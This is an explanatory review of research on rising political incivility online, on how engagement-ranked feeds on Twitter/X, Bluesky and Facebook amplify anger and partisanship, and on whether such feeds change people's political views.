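Members of Congress became ruder on Twitter between 2009 and 2019. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, scored 1.3 million of their tweets from 0 to 100 by how likely a reader was to find each one rude or disrespectful. The average rose from 11.8 to 14.5. Individual members became less civil over time, so the arrival of ruder members does not fully explain the rise. Rude tweets got more likes and retweets, and when a politician's rude tweets got unusually many, their later tweets tended to be ruder.

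According to The Psychologist, there was no similar rise in speeches on the House floor, where politicians don't receive likes, which supports the idea that they were responding to feedback. But they were also responding to events. The rise was steepest among liberal Democrats, and Frimer and colleagues attribute most of that difference to their reactions to President Trump. A Democrat who became angrier about Trump did not necessarily change her position on taxes or health care.

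Politicians who follow this feedback may be misreading the public. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) finds that politicians' negative and partisan posts get far more likes and shares than their other posts, sometimes more than twice the expected number of shares, although constituents dislike such rhetoric. The paper calls this mismatch a "social media feedback mirage". Psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Jeremy Frimer likewise found that incivility makes people less interested in what a politician has to say, even if it catches their attention. An article from SPSP, a society of psychologists, advises politicians against incivility for that reason.

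### Coverage without votes or money

A few members of Congress use personal insults often enough to make them a career strategy. Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026), in *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, call these members conflict entrepreneurs. They collected 2.2 million public statements from the 2023–24 Congress, including speeches, press releases, newsletters and posts on X. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out attacks on someone's character or motives, such as "Republicans are fascists", but not criticism of how Republicans voted. When checked against the judgement of two political scientists, the model found 92 per cent of the attacks, and 98 per cent of the statements it flagged were attacks.

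About 65 per cent of members insulted someone in fewer than 1 per cent of their statements, and another 6 per cent never did. But a few used insults in more than a fifth of their social media posts or press releases. The table shows which factors were associated with more frequent personal attacks.

| Outcome | Link with personal attacks |
|---|---|
| Cable news coverage | Much more |
| Retweets on X | 606 per post with an attack, 244 per post with critical policy debate |
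| Likes on X | 2,369 per post with an attack, 760 per post with critical policy debate |
| Campaign donations | None |
| Vote share | None, after adjusting for the district's usual partisanship |
| Places on powerful committees | Fewer in the House, no difference in the Senate |
| Bills introduced or cosponsored | None |
| Growth in personal wealth | None |

Members who insulted others got much more news coverage. A member who devoted 5 per cent of her statements to attacks got about as much cable coverage as one who devoted 45 per cent to criticising policies. The 25 most insulting members got more coverage than the 75 least insulting combined. But this does not prove that the insults caused the coverage. Members who are already famous may feel freer to insult people, and television producers may invite them for other reasons.

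The result for votes is weaker than it looks because Jacob and colleagues used margins from the November 2022 elections, which were held before the members made any of the statements in the study. The comparison shows that members who later used more insults had done no better or worse in 2022, but it cannot show how the insults affected their votes. Politicians may expect attacks to help them, since the rate of attacks rose sharply in the months before the 2024 election.

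The typical conflict entrepreneur raises no more money than her colleagues, but there is at least one exception. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a combative Republican from Georgia, raised far more than the average House member. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, only about 11 per cent of her donations came from constituents in Georgia, and much of her support came from Florida, Texas and California. A famous enough politician can evidently turn national attention into donations from across the country.

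### Insults and extreme positions

Hostility and extremity overlap only in part. Among Republicans, the more conservative members made more personal attacks than the moderates. Among Democrats, attacks increased with distance from the centre up to a point, but the most extreme members made fewer than the typical Democrat. A researcher who used personal attacks to measure extremity would therefore mistake some of the most left-wing members for moderates.

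Jacob and colleagues found that attacks were associated with more coverage even after adjusting for how extreme each member was. Cable news therefore seems to favour insults whatever the speaker's policies. The study was designed to measure the effect of rhetoric, so it is harder to tell whether cable news also favours extreme policies.

The studies of shares and clicks leave the same gap. To test whether position itself attracts attention, researchers would have to compare messages that propose different policies in the same tone. For example, they could show some people a polite proposal to cut a bus subsidy by a tenth and others an equally polite proposal to abolish it. None of the experiments on headlines or toxic posts did this, so although they give good reason to expect competition for attention to make messages more hostile, they give little reason to expect it to make policies more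 extreme.

### Whose reactions count

Most people on social media read far more than they write. Over six months, the participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment saw 196 million posts and comments and wrote 1.2 million, or about one for every 160 they saw. Hostile political material also comes disproportionately from a few places. Fulay and Roy found that a small number of Reddit communities produced a large share of the site's polarizing rhetoric.

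People who post about politics also differ from other users. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied outrage in one group of users who had tweeted about the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh and another who had tweeted about an airline passenger dragged off an overbooked plane. The Kavanaugh group belonged to more ideologically extreme networks and expressed more outrage. A politician who judges public opinion by the replies to her political posts hears mainly from people like the Kavanaugh group.

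Some people who engage with political posts do not support the person posting. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes research finding that political engagement often comes from anger, and cites Kamala Harris's account on X, where many of the comments appear to come from her opponents. Engagement with posts about sport or fashion is a better sign that people like what they see than engagement with political posts.

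Likes also come from a tiny part of the electorate. The average House district has about 760,000 residents. Even if all 2,369 likes on a typical attack came from the member's own district, they would represent about one resident in 320, and many come from elsewhere. Jacob and colleagues found no link between how often members used insults and how much people in their districts disliked the other party, so members who insult more do not seem to be reflecting unusually hostile voters.

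Suppose a district has 100 voters, of whom 60 dislike a politician's insult and 40 enjoy it. Only five of them react online, four with a like and one with a complaint, and 20 admirers in other states like the post. The politician sees 24 likes and one complaint. If she treats that as a poll of her district, she will wrongly conclude that most of her voters enjoyed the insult.

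## Do feeds ranked by engagement show people more extreme content?

Likes can mislead politicians about their voters, and on platforms that rank feeds by engagement, they also affect what other users see. Researchers who compared these feeds with chronological ones on Twitter and Bluesky found more anger and hostility in the ranked feeds, and somewhat more partisanship. It is much less clear whether ranking also favours positions further from the centre.

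### How engagement ranking works

The software first gathers candidates for a user's feed. Some are recent posts from accounts she follows, and others are popular posts by strangers. For each candidate, it estimates how likely she is to react in various ways, based on what she and people like her have reacted to before. On TikTok in 2021, according to Milli and colleagues, these predictions reportedly covered how long a user would watch a video and whether she would like it or comment on it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight chosen by the company and adds up the results:

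*score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + ...*

It then puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. If a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a recipe and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, the recipe scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If she has a 5 per cent chance of liking an insult and a 4 per cent chance of replying to it, the insult scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 and appears above the recipe.

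The software then uses her reactions in its next round of predictions. If she replies to the insult, even to complain, it will predict that she will reply to similar posts. Posts near the top also reach more people and collect more reactions, which makes them look more popular in the next round.

A larger example shows how this can go against what most people want. Suppose 100 people could see either a centrist post or a hostile one. Sixty are moderates who mildly like the centrist post and ignore the hostile one. Twenty support the hostile post, and the other 20 are the people it attacks.

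| Post | Who might react | Chance that each reacts | Expected reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist | 60 moderates | 10% | 6 |
| Hostile | 20 supporters | 40% | 8 |
| Hostile | 20 opponents | 20% | 4 |

The hostile post ranks first, with 12 reactions to the centrist post's 6. But if all 100 people had to choose one post to see, 80 would choose the centrist one (the 60 moderates and the 20 opponents under attack). If the platform ignored the opponents' reactions, the hostile post would still lead by 8 to 6. It would fall behind only if the platform counted those reactions against it. Subtracting them, for example, would give it a score of 4.

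This calculation assumes that everyone sees the same ranking. With a fully personalised ranking, the 60 moderates would see the centrist post first, because they never react to the hostile one. The supporters and opponents would see the hostile post first, although the opponents would rather not see it. Real feeds fall in between, because a post's overall popularity helps determine whether the software considers showing it to people who do not follow its author.

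### If people with extreme views react more

The hostile post ranks higher because the people who care about it react more readily than moderates. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models mathematically what happens when people with extreme views react more.

In the model, people's views form a bell curve around a middle position, and so do the positions of the news items on a platform. People tend to click on items from their own side and on items near the top of the ranking. After clicking, a person may "highlight" (like or share) the item, but only if it is close to her own view. Each click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and each highlight adds a further amount, η, which the platform chooses.

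The chance that a person is the sort who highlights things rises with her distance from the middle. In the simplest version of the model, it is

*1 − e^(−z²/2)*

where *z* is her distance from the middle in standard deviations. The table applies this formula to a bell curve with 100 people at the middle position.

| Distance from the middle | People at that position | Chance of being a highlighter | Highlighters |
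|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 61 | 39% | 24 |
| 2 | 14 | 86% | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 99% | 1 |

When the ranking ignores highlights, people mostly click on items near the middle. As η, the weight given to highlights, rises, items with many highlights move up the ranking and attract more clicks, until the clicks form two peaks, one on each side. In a simulation by Germano and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 100 increased an index of the gap between the two sides' reading from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that wants engagement has a reason to choose a high η.

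However, the model predicts that ranking will mainly favour fairly partisan material, making the centre less visible, with little benefit to the fringe. In the table, there are more highlighters about one standard deviation from the middle than further out, because so few people hold the most extreme views.

Germano and colleagues also conclude that a higher η increases misinformation, because people click on items further from the truth. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that the truth lies at the middle of public opinion, and on many political questions the middle view could be wrong.

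The results reverse if everyone is equally likely to highlight. Moderates then supply most of the highlights because they are the largest group, and raising η concentrates clicks near the middle. Germano and colleagues think this may describe subjects such as films and restaurants. For politics, they cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the two ends of the ideological range shared a disproportionate amount of the political news but not of the sport and entertainment news.

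### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook began giving more weight to shares, comments and other active reactions and less to clicks. In the model, this is an increase in η. Germano and colleagues used surveys from before and after the change to test whether people exposed to it became more extreme than people who were not.

The Italian data come from interviews with 26,558 people between June 2017 and June 2018. Before the change, 36 per cent of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate range of centre-left to centre-right. Afterwards, this share rose by about 5 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who did not. The US data cover 11,234 survey responses from 2016 to 2019 from users of Facebook and other social media. Before the change, 19 per cent called themselves very liberal or very conservative. Afterwards,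 this share rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media.

Affective polarization also rose more among the Italian internet users. The article's text gives this as about 0.9 standard deviations, but its table shows a rise of 0.067 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57, which is about 0.12 standard deviations.

These results fit the model, but they are weak evidence about what Facebook showed people. The surveys recorded where respondents placed themselves politically and did not examine their feeds. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, so the analysis relied on general internet use as a proxy. The Italian effect also appeared only in the third month after the change, close to the March 2018 general election. Leaving out January to March does not weaken the result, but the election could have affected internet users differently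 than non-users in later months too. In the United States, moderates leaving Facebook would make the remaining users look more extreme even if nobody had changed their views.

Random assignment gives better evidence about opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used it in an experiment on X and found a conservative shift in opinions. But to learn what ranking shows people, researchers have to look at the posts themselves.

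### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli and colleagues did this for 806 participants, using the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed and chronological feed. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Participants' judgement | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all posts | +0.47 |
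| Author's anger, political posts | +0.75 |
| Author's animosity towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about her own side | +0.08 |
| Wants to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wants to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

The clearest difference was in anger, especially in political posts. Partisanship and animosity rose by smaller amounts. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the posts and found the same general pattern. The result therefore does not depend entirely on how participants read the posts. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole.

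Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, so it showed them some things they wanted. But they gave its political posts lower ratings, which resembles the example with 100 people, where the opponents react to a post they would rather not see.

An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten posts each participant most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's.

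But it had a serious drawback, because nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other side. For example, if a Democrat rejected rude Republican posts but welcomed equally rude Democratic ones, a feed based on her answers would remove insults against Democrats and keep insults against Republicans.

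A small change to the method largely avoided this. When a participant wanted several posts equally, Milli and colleagues put those without out-group animosity first. This greatly reduced hostility without giving people more posts from their own side than the ranked or chronological feeds did. The researchers could choose from only about 20 posts for each person, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected. A larger pool might give better results, because someone who rejects every rude post from the other party might welcome a polite one.

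### An experiment on Bluesky

Milli and colleagues could observe Twitter's ranking but not control it. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady, Doyle and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter that lets outsiders supply custom rankings. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Of these, 1,475 completed the study.

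The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement. It took the posts that had drawn the most reactions across Bluesky in the past day and week, then picked those most similar to posts the user had liked before. The second feed was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", also used predicted engagement, but it moved political posts down if they were toxic or came from people who posted more than five times a day, and moved constructive ones up.

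According to Northwestern University, the engagement feed contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* (2026) reports a 57.3 per cent increase in political posts alone after the election, so the 80 per cent figure may apply mainly to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If a chronological feed had that proportion, a 57 per cent increase would make nearly two-fifths of the engagement feed political.

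Unusually, the chronological feed in this experiment drew on posts from all of Bluesky, whereas Milli and colleagues used posts from accounts each participant followed. The Bluesky comparison therefore shows how the engagement feed differed from the platform's typical content. All the participants identified with a party, and many probably followed political accounts, which could explain some of the extra political content.

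Users' own history is a less likely explanation for the extra toxicity. Posts from accounts that participants did not follow were consistently more toxic than posts from accounts they followed. At the peak, 15.8 per cent of posts from unfollowed accounts were toxic, compared with 10.0 per cent from followed accounts. Brady, Doyle and colleagues conclude that popularity across the whole platform did more to amplify toxic posts than each user's own history. In the example with 100 people, the moderates would see the hostile post because it had collected 12 reactions from everyone else.

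The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. The study's supplement shows that the ranking formula included a penalty for toxicity, so some of the reduction came directly from that penalty. Kellogg Insight, however, attributes the reduction to limiting the influence of extreme users, without any instruction to moderate content.

Despite its bonus for constructive posts, the diversified feed contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed. It moved down frequent posters, who wrote many of Bluesky's constructive posts as well as many of its toxic ones. About a tenth of constructive posts also expressed outrage, which helped them rank higher in the engagement feed. A typical one made a reasoned argument about policy and ended with a sentence of moral condemnation.

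### What Bluesky users thought was normal

The engagement feed also led participants to think that people in their network disliked the other party more, particularly after the election.

Before the election, people with the engagement feed saw more political and toxic posts than people with the chronological feed, but their estimates of how much of each Bluesky contained were 3 to 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their estimates of how acceptable others found toxic posts were also about 5 points lower, both before and after the election. By contrast, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports that ranking by engagement on a simulated platform made people overestimate how normal moral and emotional political posts were.

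Brady suggests that toxic posts on a real network attract visible complaints, from which readers infer that other people disapprove. If so, readers don't judge what is acceptable only by what they see most often. But Brady proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it does not account for the lower estimates of how much toxic content there was.

Participants did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Hardly any of them reacted to toxic posts, according to Kellogg Insight, which suggests that a small group both writes these posts and supplies most of the reactions to them. The study required participants to log in twice a day and post or react at least three times a week, which could have hidden changes in how much they used the platform.

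This result is compatible with the evidence that people learn outrage from likes. The experiment changed what participants read but not what their followers read, so participants' outraged posts got about as many likes as before. An experiment on a small fraction of users cannot measure how people change what they post when a platform changes the ranking for everyone.

### Posts that conflict with users' values

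In the model by Germano and colleagues, people like or share only items close to their own views. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* describes a study of X that suggests disagreement matters too.

Ziv Epstein and his colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They compared the posts in each user's "For You" feed, which X ranks by engagement, with those in the "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to gain visibility in the ranked feed than posts that matched them. The researchers think this happens because users engage more with content they disagree with and X's ranking gives particular weight to replies.

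That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. People tend to follow accounts that share their values, so any feed that adds posts by strangers will probably match a user's values less well, even if it picks the strangers at random. A better test would compare the ranked feed with a random selection from the same pool of followed accounts and strangers.

The right fix for a feed depends on who is reacting to hostile posts. Giving replies less weight could help if the reactions come mostly from angry opponents, but it would do little if they come mostly from keen supporters. In the earlier example, the hostile post still ranks higher, by 8 to 6, when the ranking ignores its opponents.

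### Hostility, partisanship or extreme positions

None of these experiments measured how far a post's policy position was from the centre. The partisanship score used by Milli and colleagues comes closest, but it may partly reflect how angry a post is. Brady, Doyle and colleagues used software to label political posts on Bluesky as left-leaning, moderate, right-leaning or unclear, so a post in favour of slightly higher taxes and one in favour of abolishing private property could both count as left-leaning.

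The most direct evidence about extreme positions comes from an earlier and much larger study by Huszár and colleagues (2022), a team of Twitter staff and academics. In an experiment with about 2 million people, they randomly gave some users a chronological feed. Twitter's ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, according to a summary of the study in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025). But Huszár and colleagues found no evidence that the ranking amplified users in politically extreme groups.

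This result counts against the idea that engagement ranking favours extremists in general, and the study's size makes it hard to dismiss. However, a person's political group is a poor guide to how extreme their individual posts are, since a mainstream politician may propose something radical and a far-right one may post about local events. The study also predates Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, so its findings may not apply to the later ranking.

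Efstratiou and colleagues examined that later period by reanalysing the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. They matched 188 left-leaning participants to 188 right-leaning ones and looked at which accounts gained visibility from the ranking. Right-leaning accounts gained the most, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

Accounts gained visibility if they posted more agitating content or if Musk had replied to them or shared their posts. After Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for these factors and for whether Twitter had verified the account, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared, so their political leaning does not seem to have been the reason for it. Musk's own account reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. These are correlations from one platform in one month, and Musk's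 influence may be specific to Twitter.

The ranking also changed which kinds of account people saw. Six news organisations, including the New York Times, the Associated Press and Fox News, were among the ten accounts that reached the most participants in the chronological feed. None of the six was in the ranked feed's top ten, and several partisan commentators had taken their place. Some of these commentators hold views well to the right of the average voter, so a ranking that rewards agitation can make extreme positions more visible as a side effect.

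There is strong evidence that engagement ranking amplifies anger and hostility, since both the Twitter audit and the Bluesky experiment found this effect. There is also reasonably good evidence that it amplifies partisanship, though that effect is smaller and harder to separate from tone. The evidence that it favours extreme positions in themselves is weak, and the largest study found none. An extremist who writes calmly probably gains little from engagement ranking, and a moderate could gain more by writing more angrily than by taking more extreme positions.

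## Do engagement-ranked feeds change people's political views?

Experiments show that ranked feeds can change people's political views, but the effects are small and people do not generally become more extreme. On X, a ranked feed moved some users' opinions on policy and current events to the right. People felt slightly warmer toward the other party when they saw less hostility and slightly colder when they saw more. The largest experiments, on Facebook and Instagram, changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

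### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns both platforms, ran these experiments with a group of academics during the 2020 presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. The treatments lasted three months.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. But their opinions on issues and dislike of the other party did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the ranked feed.

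In a related experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from users' Facebook feeds. According to the science news site Scimex, this cut political content by nearly 20 per cent and political news by more than half. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea that hearing mostly from their own side makes people more extreme. They used Facebook's estimates of users' politics to identify the friends, pages and groups that leaned the same way as each user. About half of what the median American user saw came from these like-minded sources, and 15 per cent came from sources on the other side.

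The researchers moved like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of the experiment's 23,377 participants. These sources supplied 36 per cent of what the treated users saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. Content from the other side rose from 21 to 28 per cent, and sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference. None of eight measures of political attitudes detectably changed. One of them was ideological extremity, so the experiment is a rare direct test of whether a feed pushes people away from the centre. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any measure.

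The treatment may have been too weak to matter, because politics makes up only about 7 per cent of what the median user sees on Facebook. A typical participant in the control group saw 267 posts a day. If the median user's proportions applied to her, about 18 of those posts were political, and ten of the 18 came from like-minded sources. Cutting those ten by a third would remove three or four posts a day, and she could still hear about politics from television and friends. Treated users also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

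### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) challenged the chronological-feed experiment because Meta had changed its ranking while the experiment was running. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, meant to limit false claims about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues had not mentioned them. They had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 per cent smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, which made the ranking look beneficial. Using other Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

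The emergency changes could explain part of the difference between the feeds, but probably not all of it. Suppose untrustworthy content made up 10 per cent of the chronological feed and therefore 5.9 per cent of the ranked one. If the changes cut the ranked figure by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 7.8 per cent without them, which is still below 10. This check is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the exact dates of most of the changes are not public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the changes from a leaked congressional memo. Meta withdrew several by early December, before the experiment ended.

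Guess and colleagues stood by their results. According to Jackson, they replied that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their original article that a different ranking might have produced different results. Courthouse News reports that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

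The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects how to interpret the attitude results. If the control group had an unusually clean feed, switching to a chronological one might change attitudes more in an ordinary year. However, a later experiment on X also found that switching off a ranked feed did not change opinions, so the emergency changes probably don't fully explain the lack of effect.

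### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran that experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on separately from the effect of switching it off.

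| Percentage of users who | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

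Turning on the ranked feed moved users' opinions to the right. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, with a 95 per cent range of 0.04 to 0.21. Users also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans care about, such as inflation, immigration and crime. After seven weeks, their answers about Trump and Zelensky resembled those of people who had used the ranked feed all along.

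Switching the ranking off had no such effect. The estimated change in the index was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. This comparison had about three times as many people as the other, so it was precise enough to rule out an equally large shift back to the left. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

The most likely reason for the asymmetry is that the ranking changed whom people followed. It showed users slightly more conservative posts and more posts from political activists, while the share from news organisations fell from 27 per cent to 11 per cent. People new to the ranked feed began following conservative activists whose posts it showed them, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds even if they had switched back to chronological order. By the end, the chronological feeds available to these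 users contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

Suppose a woman follows 20 accounts, and over several weeks she finds and follows five more through the ranked feed. If she then turns the ranking off, a fifth of the accounts in her feed will still be ones she found through it. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may have found many more this way, so turning the ranking off changes less than one might expect.

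This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiment does not prove it. The users who started with a chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they were older and better educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for personality. Also, the comparison that showed a change in followed accounts included only 556 people.

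### A shift to the right and a shift to the extremes

A feed can shift people's views to the right without making them more extreme overall. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), Democrats might be at 2, independents at 5 and Republicans at 8. If a feed moves everyone 0.2 to the right, Republicans end up further from the old centre and Democrats nearer to it, but the gap between the parties is still 6. If only independents and Republicans move, the gap grows to 6.2.

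The results on X look more like the second case, since Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The effect on opinions about the Trump investigations was strongest for the criticisms that the fewest people accepted. Gauthier and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect was concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters, so some people on the right may have moved further from the centre on that subject. But inflation and crime are mainstream concerns, and a voter who gives them more weight has not obviously become more extreme. The experiment did not measure how far people's positions were from the middle of public opinion.

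The direction of the shift probably reflects X in 2023 more than engagement ranking in general. X's ranking favoured conservative posts for both Democrats and Republicans. A ranking that amplified both sides equally could have a different effect.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how prominently X showed one kind of post, rather than switching a whole ranking on or off. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension targeted posts with at least four of these features, which made up about a tenth of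 what participants normally saw.

The experiment lasted ten days, with three days of unaltered feeds followed by seven of treatment. One group had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, another had extra hostile posts inserted, and each had its own control group. At the end, participants rated the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
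|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Feeling toward the other party | 2.1 degrees warmer | 2.5 degrees colder |
| 95 per cent range | 0.2 to 4.1 warmer | 0.2 to 4.8 colder |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | 5.1 points lower | 5.1 points higher |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in feeling to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. This comparison describes only the size of the change after the week-long treatment. The researchers took the final measurement the day after the treatment ended, so they do not know how long the change lasted. The effect on anger had already disappeared by then. Both ranges also come close to including zero.

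Adding a hostile post may have a larger effect than removing one. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of which would have been hostile without the treatments. The 91 per cent cut removed roughly 15 of those and the 23 per cent increase added about four, yet the two treatments had effects of similar size. The added posts agreed with the participant's own politics, which could have made them more persuasive. The uncertainty ranges are also wide enough that the difference per post may be due to chance.

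Both groups remained on X's ranked feed, so the experiment measures the effect of hostile posts, not of engagement ranking. The link to ranking depends on separate evidence that ranked feeds contain more hostility, and ordinary ranking changes the amount of hostility much less than a 91 per cent cut does.

It is unclear whether the cleaner feed reduced engagement on X. A 2024 preprint reported no significant change in time spent or in the rate of likes, but The Decoder reports that users with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

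### Five alternative rankings

Stray and colleagues used a similar browser extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, their six-month experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. Each participant was randomly assigned to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives:

- The first moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
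- The second did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats or Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

Averaged across the five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer toward the other party and partly because they felt cooler toward their own. The second and fifth rankings had the clearest effects, at a little over 0.04 standard deviations each. The rankings had no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy for the other side.

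A result this small could be a fluke. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If the rankings had affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test. But all five rankings pointed toward less polarization, and the reduction is similar to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. Together, the two studies make a small real effect fairly likely.

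Most of the new rankings slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. The ranking that favoured posts with appeal to both parties instead reduced time on X and had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit. X's own ranking therefore does not seem to maximise the time people spend there, and some less divisive feeds might increase it. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, particularly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

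### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform and length of treatment | Change to the feed | Feelings about the parties | Policy opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | Ranking off | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | No detectable change | No detectable change |
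| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 7 weeks | Ranking on | No detectable change | 0.12 standard deviations to the right |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 7 weeks | Ranking off | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 7 days | Hostile posts moved down or up | About 2 degrees warmer or colder | Not reported |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, up to 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller | Not reported |

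Switching off a feed's ranking is a poor test of the effects it has already had. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare it to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. They would hardly lose any fluency, but this would not show that they had learned nothing from the app. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether are different because participants also lose contact with the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that one such experiment, on Facebook in 2018, reduced political polarization.

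Results also depend on which attitudes a study measures. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side (affective polarization) have usually built up over many years. People may have much weaker opinions about a new criminal investigation or a foreign leader, and a few weeks of different posts can change those more easily. This could explain why switching on X's ranking changed opinions on the news but not affective polarization.

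Piccardi and colleagues did change how people felt about the other party, probably because they targeted hostile posts specifically. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content.

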